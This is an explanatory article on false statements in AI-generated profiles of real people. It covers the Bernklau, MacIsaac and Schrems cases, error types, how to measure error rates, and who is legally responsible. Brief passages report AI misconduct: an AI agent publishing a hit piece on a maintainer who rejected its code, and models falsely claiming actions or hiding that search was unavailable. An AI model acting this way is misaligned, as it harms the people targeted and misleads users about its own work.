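# Accountability for errors in AI-generated dossiers about real people

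## What an AI-generated dossier is and how it goes wrong

An AI-generated dossier, or profile, is an account of one identifiable person written wholly or partly by a language model. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text which words tend to follow which, and uses this to write new text. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI Overviews above Google's search results all run on language models. A dossier can be three sentences about a neighbour or a long background report with photographs and a list of personality traits. The person may be a senator or someone who has never appeared in a newspaper.

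Credit bureaus, private detectives and newspaper libraries kept files on people long before language models existed. Those files took hours and money to compile, and somebody had usually read the sources. A language model can produce a profile in minutes for very little money, almost anyone can request one, and the person described normally never hears of it. In August 2025, Whitebridge.ai, a Lithuanian company that sells reports on people's online presence, put its totals at about 2.6 million people searched and 560,000 reports generated, according to a complaint against it by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025).

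Some AI-generated dossiers attribute to a person a crime, membership or opinion that is invented or belongs to someone else. The right correction depends on where the error came from. A sentence copied from a web page, a claim that exists only in a model's training, and a warning label that software put on someone's holiday photographs each need a different fix.

### Four ways of making a dossier

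The simplest way to generate a dossier uses only the model's training. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts the next word of its training text well. This leaves the model with a tendency to produce certain words after a certain name, not a set of records about people. When a user asks who someone is, the model produces a likely continuation word by word, whether the training text contained a thousand pages about that person or one line.

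Errors enter this process in two ways. When little has been written about a person, the model fills the gaps with details common in similar biographies. The *New York Times* report reprinted as Business Standard's *AI deception* lists a lack of online information as one cause of invented biographical details. When a person's name often appears near accounts of what other people did, the model can attribute those actions to that person.

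Neither error is stored in a record that an engineer can edit. Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb, asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date of birth for him. According to the complaint that Fortune (2024) described, the company replied that this was impossible. ChatGPT had no field for his birthday that anyone could overwrite.

Developers have since trained models to decline more of these questions. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers' October report on their openly published model, describes attempts to make the model invent a lawsuit against a private person. The model reportedly refused in the vast majority of cases, and the remaining answers carried disclaimers or had no reasonable link to a real person. Results varied widely by language and name, so a high average refusal rate does not guarantee protection for any particular person.

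The second way adds retrieval, in which the system fetches documents, usually by web search, for the model to write from. The system turns the question into a search query, selects passages from the matching pages, and has the model condense them into a summary with links. This gives the model real evidence but also introduces new errors. A search engine matches strings of letters, so a query for a common name returns pages about several different people. A passage taken out of its page may lose the line that shows who was speaking. If a page will not load, or holds little, the model can fall back on its training and write a summary that looks no different.

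*When Names Cross Scripts*, a 2026 test built on historical figures of the Mongol world, isolates the first of these problems. It contains five pairs of different people with identical names. Given only the names, all five models tested either treated each pair as one person or otherwise failed to separate it. Source evidence improved the results greatly, and one model, Sol, separated four pairs and abstained on the fifth. Five pairs is a tiny sample, and the models were asked directly about identity. A system writing a profile may never check whether its sources describe the same person.

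The third way to make a dossier is with an agent, a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out over many steps. When someone requests a background report, a planning component splits the job into smaller questions (past employers, court cases, political activity). Searching components look for answers and write summaries, and an orchestrating component assembles the report from those summaries, often without checking the original pages. A wrong identification in the first search can therefore misdirect every later one. If an early summary wrongly says the person belongs to a movement, the next query may well combine the person's name with the movement's.

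*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) checked the output of each component in three research systems for unfaithful statements and faulty citations, and found that errors did not simply build up from one step to the next. Components that summarised a single document made the fewest mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q, summaries that merged all the documents returned for a query went wrong 62.0% of the time. Later components, which worked from material already processed several times, produced fewer invented claims than earlier ones, perhaps because they ran on stronger models. Merging many documents therefore looks like the dangerous step, and in a dossier it is the step at which two people with the same name can be merged into one.

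A report can still be wrong when the final writing step is careful, because that step may faithfully repeat a false summary. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) examined every stage of six research agents' work and traced their failures largely to early errors that carried through, and to an "anchor effect", the tendency to hold on to what came first. Its questions were chosen to expose failures, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary profiles go wrong.

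The fourth way is a commercial product that rates people as well as describing them. Whitebridge is the best-documented example, though most of what follows comes from its opponent, noyb. According to noyb, the company scrapes social networks, collects photographs, news mentions and data breaches, and has AI write an analysis. noyb's *Whitebridge.ai* (2025) says the analysis includes personality traits, dos and don'ts for a conversation with the person, and a "background check" for adult, crime-related, toxic, political or religious content. Anyone can buy the result, and noyb says the company promotes it for hiring decisions.

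All the earlier errors can enter such a product at the collecting stage. The rating adds another because it reduces many posts to a label, and the buyer sees only the label. A product that scores each applicant out of a hundred removes even more detail. A score of 62 is harder to question than a sentence about a fraud trial because it contains no specific claim for a reader to doubt.

### Kinds of error

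Journalists and engineers tend to call all of these mistakes hallucinations. The word is too broad for anyone who wants a correction, because it covers both statements with no source and statements with a good source about somebody else.

A fabrication is a statement produced by the model that no source supports. An early example concerns Marietje Schaake, a Dutch politician who sat in the European Parliament for a decade and then worked on technology policy at Stanford University. In 2022, a Stanford colleague asked BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot from Meta, "Who is a terrorist?" The chatbot named Schaake, attributed the designation to "some governments and two international organizations", and then described her political career correctly.

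Two features of the BlenderBot 3 episode persist in newer systems. The colleague had not asked about Schaake, so Schaake could not have found the error by looking herself up. The correct career details also made the false statement more believable, because a reader who checked them would have found them accurate. ChatGPT likewise mixed correct details with a false claim when it described the Norwegian Arve Hjalmar Holmen as the murderer of two of his sons. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) reports a European complaint over the case.

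Identity mixing attaches facts about one person to another. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax in Canada, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. Someone there had seen a Google AI Overview that falsely said he had been convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child over the internet, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac traces the error to online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. The First Nation apologised publicly. MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million and told rdnewsNOW (*Alleged defamation*, 2026) that he had feared for his safety on stage. He dropped the suit on 29 July 2026 (105.9 The Region, 2026), so no court has examined his explanation. It is plausible, and if it is right, a shared surname was enough to cause the error. Such errors are easier to make when full names are alike.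 In 2023 an aerospace professor sued Microsoft because its Bing chatbot had merged his biography with that of a convicted terrorist with a similar name.

Role reversal is a form of misattribution in which a dossier takes facts from the right documents, and the person appears in them, but the dossier gives that person someone else's role. For example, it describes a reporter as the defendant or a lawyer as the client. The case of Martin Bernklau is a severe example.

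### The Bernklau case

Martin Bernklau reported for decades on trials at the district court in Tübingen, Germany, and later wrote a culture blog. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Copilot to see how his articles were doing. heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* quotes the answer, which described a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau from the Tübingen area who had been charged with abusing children and wards and had confessed in court, ashamed and remorseful. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that Copilot also described him as an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a mortician who exploited grieving women.

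In a German television report, which the video translation company alugha has published with an English transcript, Bernklau recalls another answer that described him as a 37-year-old drug addict and hostage-taker. When he asked Copilot whether he really was a convicted father, it replied that it was unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past had a family. Copilot also gave his real address and telephone number and, on request, a route to his home. These details made the false claims dangerous because they left no doubt about which Martin Bernklau the answer meant.

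The crimes were those of defendants whose trials Bernklau had covered. Simon Thorne, who teaches computing at Cardiff Metropolitan University, argued in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) that Bernklau's articles must have been in the training text, so the words most strongly tied to his name were about abuse, violence and fraud. In the television report, Bernd Korz, alugha's chief executive, pointed to retrieval, because Copilot combines Bing search results with a language model. Either explanation fits the published answers, and both may be true. In both cases, the error could occur even if the articles were entirely accurate. heise concluded that giving the model the original articles would not fix the mistake. Thorne suggested removing Bernklau's name from his own articles as a permanent fix, but Bernklau would then have lost credit for his life's work.

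Bernklau filed a criminal complaint for slander, but the public prosecutors in Tübingen refused to act on it. They reasoned that no crime had occurred because no real person was the author of the accusations. Criminal slander punishes a human being who makes a statement, and in German law the speaker must also know that the statement is false. Nobody at Microsoft had written that Bernklau abused children. But the reasoning is narrow. It covers only whether somebody had committed an offence, and leaves open whether a company must correct the text or pay for the damage. As reported, it also doesn't address what happens after a complaint has arrived, when people at the company do know what their product is showing the public about a named man.

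Bernklau had a little more success with data protection officials. The accusations disappeared after the Bavarian data protection office contacted Microsoft, but they returned three days later. He then told The Register, as quoted by Futurism, that Copilot now seemed to block his name entirely, although things had been changing "daily, even hourly" for three months. By late September 2024, Microsoft had added a prepared answer that explained the error and said he was not guilty.

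Microsoft otherwise referred to its terms of use, which disclaim liability for Copilot's answers. Bernklau hired a lawyer. Nearly two years later, Ibrahim (2026) reported for the broadcaster DW, in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, that Bernklau's attempt at legal action had initially failed.

Even accurate answers did Bernklau limited good. After the first news reports, The Decoder's writer asked Copilot who he was, and it correctly described him as a man whom an AI system had falsely labelled a child molester, which had become the main fact about him.

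### Invented quotations, guesses and stale facts

An invented quotation attributes words to a person who never said or wrote them. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent. A blog post under the agent's name then accused him of "gatekeeping". 404 Media could not establish at the time whether the agent had acted on its own, and the agent's human operator came forward only later. On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica ran an article on the affair with quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog, none of which he had written.

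In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that a chatbot could not open his blog, which blocks AI programs, and produced plausible quotations instead. Ars Technica admitted in its *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had generated the quotations, and called this a serious failure of its standards. Futurism confirmed that the site later dismissed the reporter.

Summaries can lead to the same result. In March 2026 the Dutch freelancer Menno van den Bos showed that 15 of 53 online posts by Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor in chief of the newspaper NRC, contained AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations. Vandermeersch explained that he had summarised reports with AI tools, trusted the summaries, and presented as direct quotes what he should have paraphrased. A writer he had misquoted rejected that excuse in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), saying there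 was nothing to paraphrase because the words did not exist. In both cases the man or his employer lost a reputation for accuracy, but the people quoted had to check what they had once said.

An unsupported inference is a guess about a person that the dossier presents as a fact. When noyb bought Whitebridge's reports on two people, it found a warning for "sexual nudity" in one and for "dangerous political content" in the other. According to noyb, both warnings were false. It speculates that the software added them to make the reports more dramatic. When the two people asked for corrections, Whitebridge demanded a qualified electronic signature, a form of digital identification that neither had.

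An AI-generated dossier can present outdated facts as current. A language model's training text stops at a certain date, and retrieval can bring up an old page as readily as a new one, so a profile may include a charge that prosecutors later dropped or a party membership that ended a decade ago. Search engines had a similar problem before chatbots. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, found that a Google search for his name still led to newspaper notices from 1998 about a forced sale of his property, over debts he had settled years before. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that a search engine can be required to remove such links.

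### Why a false view is harder to disprove than a false conviction

A conviction is an official act that a court pronounces on a specific date, under a case number, and a register either lists it or does not. In many countries, job applicants can ask the state for a certificate showing a clean record and give it to an employer.

No office certifies that a person has never held an opinion, and to prove they never said something, they would have to produce everything they ever said. When the CJR writer searched for the occasion when the words about "immersive knowledge" might have come up, Google's AI Overview pointed to a speech by someone else. Denying membership in an extremist group proves little, because a secret member would deny it too. Some statements are also too vague to be definitely false. It is unclear what evidence would refute "dangerous political content", and a seller can always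 call the phrase an estimate. A person who wants to show that a guess about their politics is wrong may also have to reveal their actual politics, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection.

A quotation with a named source is easy to check. Shambaugh knew at once that the sentences attributed to his blog were not there, and anyone could look. A politician can point to a voting record. Checking is hardest when the subject is a private person and the statement is general and unsourced, as statements in short profiles tend to be.

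Errors in a dossier can also harm people who never learn of them. The false convictions in MacIsaac's case were so grave that the organisers told him why they had cancelled, and he could answer. An employer who reads that an applicant has extreme views is more likely just to invite someone else. When false affiliations do come to light, as in the answers over which the American activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025, the target is often someone with a public following and a lawyer. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side against him, mostly where people had read its post before his reply. His count is informal, but it fits his explanation that people can't check every claim they read, while producing claims now takes almost no effort. The CJR writer describes a constant low-level anxiety among journalists that AI biographies will present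 a stray remark as one of their core beliefs, which will presumably lead some of them to say less.

### Dana Weber's profile

In this fictional case, one document contains several of these errors. Dana Weber worked for eight years as a reporter on a local newspaper and has applied for a job as a hospital press officer. Before the interviews, the recruiter orders a profile from a commercial service, whose agent searches the web, summarises what it finds and adds ratings. Four statements in the profile are false.

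| Statement in the profile | Where it came from | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| She belongs to an extremist group | A news article about another Dana Weber, in another city | Identity mixing |
| She thinks the town should close its refugee hostel | A speaker at a council meeting, whom she quoted in a report | Misattribution, by role reversal |
| She is on the far right | A guess from the two statements above and from accounts she followed for work | Unsupported inference |
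| A court convicted her of fraud in 2019 | Nothing | Fabrication |

The conviction looks the worst but is the simplest to refute, since a certificate is enough. The council report settles the question about the hostel, but the recruiter has seen only the profile. To refute the link to the extremist group, she has to show that the other Dana Weber is a different person, which may mean identifying a stranger to the company. The political label is based partly on the first two errors, but correcting them may not remove it, because the service may store the label separately from its evidence. Meanwhile, the recruiter rejects her without mentioning any of this.

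Where she lives matters because three bodies of law protect different things. European data protection law, mainly the GDPR, protects her interest in how others handle information about her and requires that information to be accurate. It can apply to the profile even if no recruiter ever opens it. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act protects people whom others judge based on a report when they seek credit, insurance or work, so it matters who supplied the profile and that the recruiter wanted it for a hiring decision. Defamation law protects her reputation. A claim depends on whether someone published a damaging falsehood about her to at least one other person, and with what degree of fault, typically at least negligence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this test to the companies that create language models.

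## Recording the error and measuring how often it appears

A person who discovers a false statement in a dossier has usually seen one answer on one day, sometimes on somebody else's screen. A provider, court or regulator will ask exactly what the system produced and whether it still produces it. Good records show what it produced. Whether the statement will reappear can only be estimated as a probability, because the software picks each word partly at random from the model's likely continuations, so the same question can get a different answer each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

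### What to keep

| Keep | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt and all earlier messages in the same chat | Earlier messages shape the answer, and a cropped prompt invites the charge that the user asked for the falsehood |
| The full answer, as text and as an image | Correct details show which person the answer means |
| Product, subscription plan, model name and version, effort setting | One product can run several models |
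| Date, time, country and language | Search results and models change |
| Account settings: memory, custom instructions, web search on or off | Some of them add text to the prompt that the user doesn't see |
| The cited sources, saved as copies | The pages may change, and an accurate page shows that the error arose in the system |
| Everyone else who saw the answer, with their copies | Their copies show that it reached other people, and what it cost |

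The last row is often the hardest to fill in. Dana Weber needs the recruiter's copy of her profile, because a newly generated one may differ. European data protection law and the Fair Credit Reporting Act give people some rights to see such a file, but emailing the recruiter to ask for it may be quicker.

A model's name doesn't fully identify it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each question, and smaller versions that took over when a user reached a usage limit. In August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but left the July version running in its coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). Free users got a different default model, and subscribers on two plans got a slider for the model's effort. A complaint that mentions only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could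 refer to either of two models. The provider should be able to look up the version from the product, plan and date if the screen doesn't show it.

The cited pages need to be saved on the same day. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026), staff at a Chicago university checked an agent's dossiers on medical researchers. When a link failed, they couldn't always tell whether the model had made up the address or a real page had since disappeared.

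A screenshot alone is weak evidence. Anyone can forge one with a browser's built-in editing tools, and screenshots often omit the prompt. Even a genuine screenshot proves only that the system produced the answer once. An exported chat or a link to the conversation is better because the provider can check it against its own logs. A second person who repeats the query from another account can also serve as a witness.

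The same weakness applies when a provider tries the query once, gets a harmless answer and closes the complaint. Copilot's accusations against Martin Bernklau disappeared, then returned three days later. But a single false answer can do harm if a recruiter reads it, however rarely the system repeats it.

### How many queries it takes

Suppose the false statement appears in a share p of all answers. One query misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

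1 − (1 − p)^n

If an error appears in 2% of responses, ten queries have only an 18% chance of showing it at least once. The probability that n queries all miss an error with rate p is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing the error, this must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For a 2% error rate that comes to 148.3, so 149 queries are needed.

| Share of answers with the error | Queries for a 95% chance of seeing it |
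|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same equation also applies when a tester runs n queries and never sees the error. The true rate is then below about 3/n with 95% confidence, meaning that if the rate were any higher, a clean run that long would happen less than one time in twenty. Thirty clean answers put the rate below 10%, and 150 put it below 2%, but no number of clean answers brings the limit to zero. The 3 comes from ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3, and from ln(1 − p) being close to −p when p is small.

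Whether a 0.1% limit on false answers is good enough depends on how often people ask about the person. If users ask about a senator a million times a year, the limit allows a thousand false answers a year. If about twenty people a year ask about Dana Weber, it allows one every fifty years.

When the error does appear, the tester can report a rate, but a small sample gives an imprecise one. Three errors in 50 answers is a rate of 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 17%. It helps to fix the number of queries beforehand, because someone who stops at the first false answer and reports "one in four" will tend to overstate the rate. It also helps to write down what counts as the error before seeing the results, because the decision is then easier to defend. For example, an answer that Dana Weber "has been linked to" an extremist group should probably count. Using another model to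 count the errors saves time but adds mistakes. When OpenAI compared its automatic fact-checker with human checkers, the two agreed on 75% of claims.

### When the queries are not independent

The formulas assume that queries are independent and have the same probability of error. A system that searches the web breaks this assumption. If the search engine returns the same misleading page all afternoon, 150 queries run that afternoon all test the same set of search results, and nearly every answer may be wrong. If the page drops out of the results overnight, nearly every answer the next day may be right.

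Survey statisticians have a correction for queries that aren't independent. If queries come in batches of m, and the answers within a batch have a correlation of ρ, then n queries carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, with 15 queries a day for ten days and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 8, so the 150 queries count as about 19. If none of them produces the error, its rate is probably below roughly 15%, not the 2% that 150 independent queries would support. A tester rarely knows ρ, but can spread the queries over several weeks, open a new chat each time, turn memory off, and note which pages each answer cites. If the citations never change, the number of days matters more than the number of queries.

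Each wording of a prompt has its own error rate. A tester who gets a hundred and fifty error-free answers to "Who is Dana Weber?" has learned almost nothing about how often "Is there anything in Dana Weber's past an employer should know?" produces errors. If the tester combines the two, the average depends on how many of each they sent. A useful test therefore uses a few fixed prompts, including the one that produced the original error, and counts the results for each separately. It also uses the consumer product, because a model accessed through the API may run at a different temperature and without search.

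### What PersonQA measured

Nobody can look up the error rate for a particular person, but several tests give a rough idea of how often models get facts about people wrong. The best known is PersonQA, a set of questions about people whose answers can be checked against publicly available facts. OpenAI built it to elicit hallucinations, according to a passage the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, so its results don't estimate the error rate in everyday use.

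In April 2025, Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* reported PersonQA hallucination rates of 16% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, 33% for its successor o3, and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published that August for two models anyone can download, gives 49.1% for the larger and 53.2% for the smaller, both without web access. It lists o4-mini at 36.1%, twelve points lower than four months earlier on the same test, which is a reason to distrust small differences. OpenAI's later system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, state that scores for older models come from their latest versions and may not match those OpenAI first published.

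The hallucination sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contain no PersonQA score, so they do not update these figures. Both cards report results on ChatGPT conversations, on any subject, that users had flagged as containing factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the flagged mistake. OpenAI cautions that error rates on such cases should be much higher than in ordinary use. The comparison may also slightly favor a new model, because a conversation enters the set only when an earlier model has failed on it. I strongly expect Astra to be far better than o3 on facts about people, but neither card gives a figure for this.

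A hallucination rate also means little without the share of questions the model declined. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-5 thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and gave no specific answer to 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. o4-mini would rank first by correct answers, but wrong answers matter far more to the person described, because a declined question adds no false claim about them.

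### Errors in whole profiles

Short questions are a poor substitute for a profile, which may contain dozens of statements. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), a test of people-search services, notes that every result is a real person whose attributes each need separate checking. If 5% of statements are wrong and the errors are independent, a profile of 40 statements has an 87% chance of containing at least one.

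OpenAI tested its GPT-5 models partly on requests for biographies of notable people. A grading model listed every factual claim in an answer and checked the claims against the web in batches of ten. OpenAI reports that across three sets of open-ended prompts, including the biographies, GPT-5's thinking version made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, with or without browsing. *ADAM* (2025), a benchmark of biographical questions, found that supplying retrieved facts helped most with lesser-known people, but those facts came from the project's own database. Private people are a harder case than notable ones because no such database covers them, and the only facts available are those a search engine finds.

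Two 2026 studies examined agents that build complete profiles. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent little more than the name and affiliation of each of 30 consenting researchers. It produced profiles with over 90% factual accuracy in under ten minutes, for less than $3 each. At that accuracy, a long profile could still contain several false statements. Researchers with an institutional page are also easier to identify than most people.

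The Chicago study is more informative about what goes wrong. Two members of staff independently checked 507 findings about ten researchers, and both accepted or corrected 81.7% of them. Of the 93 that at least one rejected, 33 had a weak source, 22 overstated an activity as an achievement, and 16 credited the researcher with work in which their role was too small. Eight had no source and four had a broken link, which Arvan and colleagues regard as the closest the agent came to hallucination. Exaggeration was therefore more common than outright invention. Only one checker objected in 62 of the 93 cases, so even people with the source open often disagreed about what counts as an error.

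A wrong identification at the start carries through the whole dossier, as Arvan and colleagues also note. Errors therefore come in clusters, which makes the 87% above too simple. Many profiles will be entirely about the right person, and a few will be wrong almost throughout.

### People who share a name

Mixing up identities is the most likely cause of such a cluster. In *When Names Cross Scripts*, the test on Mongol-world figures, the model Qwen made 13 errors when given both names and source evidence, and in all 13 it merged two different people. It had judged ten of those pairs correctly when the names were hidden, so seeing similar names led it to override evidence it had already used properly. Some of its written explanations listed conflicting dates or roles but still concluded that the two were the same person. This result covers one model and a small set of medieval figures, but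 it suggests a simple check, which is to compare the biographical details with the names removed.

Some tools try to catch the problem earlier. *mimeo* (2026), a program that compiles the public work of experts, first uses one web search and one call to a language model to check whether a name is ambiguous. If it is and no user is available to choose the right person, the program stops. One search may well miss a private person whose namesake fills the first page of results.

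Banks face the same difficulty when they screen customers for bad press. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) relies on a model's general knowledge to judge whether an article concerns the customer, because labelled examples are scarce in this field. General knowledge is a weak basis for judging people the model has never read about. The scarcity also makes it hard to measure how often screening confuses private people who share a name, and the historical test does not replace that measurement.

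### Guessing politics and other traits

Early work on what models can infer from a person's writing treated accurate guesses as a threat to privacy. *SPARC* (2026) describes one example, a 2024 study of 520 Reddit profiles by Staab and colleagues. Wrong guesses are also a threat to the person being profiled.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.7% success at inferring eight attributes, including age, income and occupation, from SynthPAI, a set of comments that language models wrote in the role of invented people. The system cited supporting posts for over 98% of its predictions, so roughly one prediction in ten was wrong and still came with a citation. A link beside a claim about someone's views shows only where the guess came from. The measured error rate also depends on how guesses are scored. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on the first guess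 from accuracy on the first three, so a model that lists Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain for someone from Qatar fails on the first measure and succeeds on the second. First-guess accuracy is the better match for a dossier, which normally prints a single guess.

Political alignment is harder to infer. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, gave GPT-4o posts by 3,511 Debate.org users who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and by about 2,000 Reddit users whom they labelled by their standing in partisan forums. They scored the guesses with macro F1, which accounts for both missed and false labels for each party. Random guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect guessing scores 1. From one text, GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit. When the researchers combined each user's texts and kept only the most confident guesses,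 posts on general topics gave scores of 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit. The model's stated confidence helped indicate which guesses were reliable, since its least confident guesses were no better than chance and its most confident ones scored above 0.8. A profile that labels someone "far right" without a confidence level omits this information.

Both groups of users had a clear party, and the model had to choose between two. Most people a recruiter looks up are harder to classify. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a dossier, giving models with web access the X handles of 1,384 people who had described themselves in a survey and asking for their age, gender, class and politics. The models' answers on politics were the least accurate, and o3 got fewer than half right when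 choosing among three options. The survey dated from 2018, so some apparent errors may come from people who had since changed their minds. In a smaller experiment with invented accounts, the models also guessed the politics of suspended accounts, where only a name and a picture remained visible.

Models newer than GPT-4o and o3 will probably do better, but even an accurate system can be wrong about most of the people it flags when a trait is rare. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to an extremist group, and a system classifies 95% of members and 95% of non-members correctly. Among 100,000 people, it would flag 95 of the 100 members and 4,995 non-members, so fewer than 2% of the people flagged would be members. Tests with equal numbers on each side, like the one on Debate.org, don't show this effect.

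### Leading prompts

A leading prompt such as "When did Dana Weber join the group?" assumes that she joined, and a model may supply a date to fit. Models have become better at rejecting such premises but are still not reliable. OpenAI reports that on AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable or badly posed questions, GPT-5's thinking version abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

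The system's developer will look for leading prompts first. When the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over false statements, the company objected that he had elicited them. The best protection is to begin with neutral questions, keep every query, including the harmless ones, and report leading prompts separately. Leading prompts are still worth running because real users write them. A recruiter who types "any red flags?" is leading the model, and a commercial service may put the same request into a hidden prompt that neither the buyer nor the person described sees.

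### Asking the system about itself

After finding a false statement, many people ask the chatbot why it made the claim or how many others have seen it. The chatbot generates its reply the same way it generated the false statement. It normally has no access to the provider's logs or other users' chats, and it produces a plausible answer whether or not it has the facts. The figure of 2,843,917 users in Starbuck's suit against Google reportedly came from such a reply.

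Models' explanations of a single answer are unreliable too. In the X experiment, a model from the French company Mistral guessed users' traits when asked, and most of its guesses were wrong. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked it to explain its guesses, it answered that it could not read individual accounts. If that was true, the guesses had no basis. OpenAI acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken. In a test with deliberately broken browsing tools, o3's answers were deceptive 61% of the time, compared with 11% for GPT-5's thinking version.

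OpenAI tests whether a model admits that its search tool is unavailable. At the highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A tester should therefore check the list of pages the system opened, where the product shows one, rather than ask the model whether it searched.

The provider can do better than either, because it may be able to tell from its logs who received the statement, and it can replay old questions. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use, had the new model rewrite the last answer, and estimated how often each kind of bad answer would appear per 100,000 answers. For one group of behaviours, the estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. Nothing obvious prevents a provider from doing the same with past questions about one named person, which would measure how often the error appears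 in answers to questions people really asked.

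## Finding out who answers for the dossier

A provider's logs can show how often a false statement appears, but someone else may be responsible for correcting it. There are up to six parties between the text a model learned from and a decision about a person, and each controls something the others can't change.

| Party | Controls | Can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The trained weights | Later versions of the model, but not copies that other people have downloaded |
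| Provider | Web search, hidden prompts, output filters, logs | Future answers, and sometimes past ones if the logs show who received them |
| Data supplier, such as a newspaper, data broker or search index | The pages and records that the system fetches | A wrong or outdated record |
| Person who prompted the system | The question, and what happens to the answer | Their own copy and the copies they passed on |
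| Employer or official who relied on the dossier | The decision | The decision and the file behind it |
| Republisher | Its own version | That version, with a correction its readers will see |

One company often has several of these roles. Google trains the model behind AI Overviews, runs the product and maintains the search index that feeds it. A small profiling service may instead rent a model from one company, buy search results from another, and add little more than a prompt. It can't change the model's weights, but it can filter the answers and stop selling a profile it knows to be wrong. Some sellers say their customers are responsible. Eightfold, whose software ranks job applicants, contends that it only supplies software to employers.

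The data supplier may have nothing to correct, as with Martin Bernklau's accurate court reports. The model developer is often the hardest party to reach. New EU product liability rules hold makers of defective software, including AI, liable without proof of fault. The rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a ruined reputation alone.

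Someone who needs a job this month should contact the employer first, because a recruiter can reopen a decision in a day, while a developer may take months to release another model. They should contact the provider next, because until it acts, the next person to ask may get the same answer.

### Four questions that decide which law applies

The first thing to establish is where the person described lives, because that largely determines whether they have a general right to correct information about themselves. The GDPR covers companies established in the EU, and companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Citizenship doesn't matter, so an American in Vienna can use it against a Californian chatbot company that serves Austria, but an Austrian in Ohio usually can't unless the company is established in the EU. Britain kept nearly the same rules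 after leaving the EU. The US has no federal equivalent, but California and a number of other states let residents ask certain businesses to correct data about them, generally excluding publicly available information.

Responsibility also depends on what the dossier was used for, especially in the US. The Fair Credit Reporting Act can cover a profile that a company sells to employers, but may not cover the same text when a curious neighbour gets it from a chatbot. In Europe, purpose matters mainly for exceptions. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, which exempts the neighbour but not the company that runs the chatbot. Member states must also make exceptions for journalism where free expression requires them.

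The next step is to list the people who received the dossier. Someone who looks themselves up and shows the result to nobody may have a data protection complaint but normally has no defamation claim. Each recipient may also hold a copy. If a recruiter has forwarded a profile to three managers, correcting the seller's database still leaves four wrong copies in the employer's mailboxes.

Finally, did a public authority make or keep the dossier? If so, it has duties that a company doesn't.

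### Rules for public authorities

The Privacy Act of 1974 applies to US federal agencies and protects citizens and lawful permanent residents. It covers records that an agency retrieves by a person's name, number or other identifier. An agency must keep the records it uses to make decisions about people accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair to them. Where practical, it must collect information directly from the person if that information could cause them to lose a federal right, benefit or privilege.

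The Act also forbids records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as speech, religion and assembly, unless a statute or the person authorises the record or it falls within the scope of authorised law enforcement. Outside these exceptions, a section on someone's political views would be hard to justify in a federal dossier even if it were entirely true.

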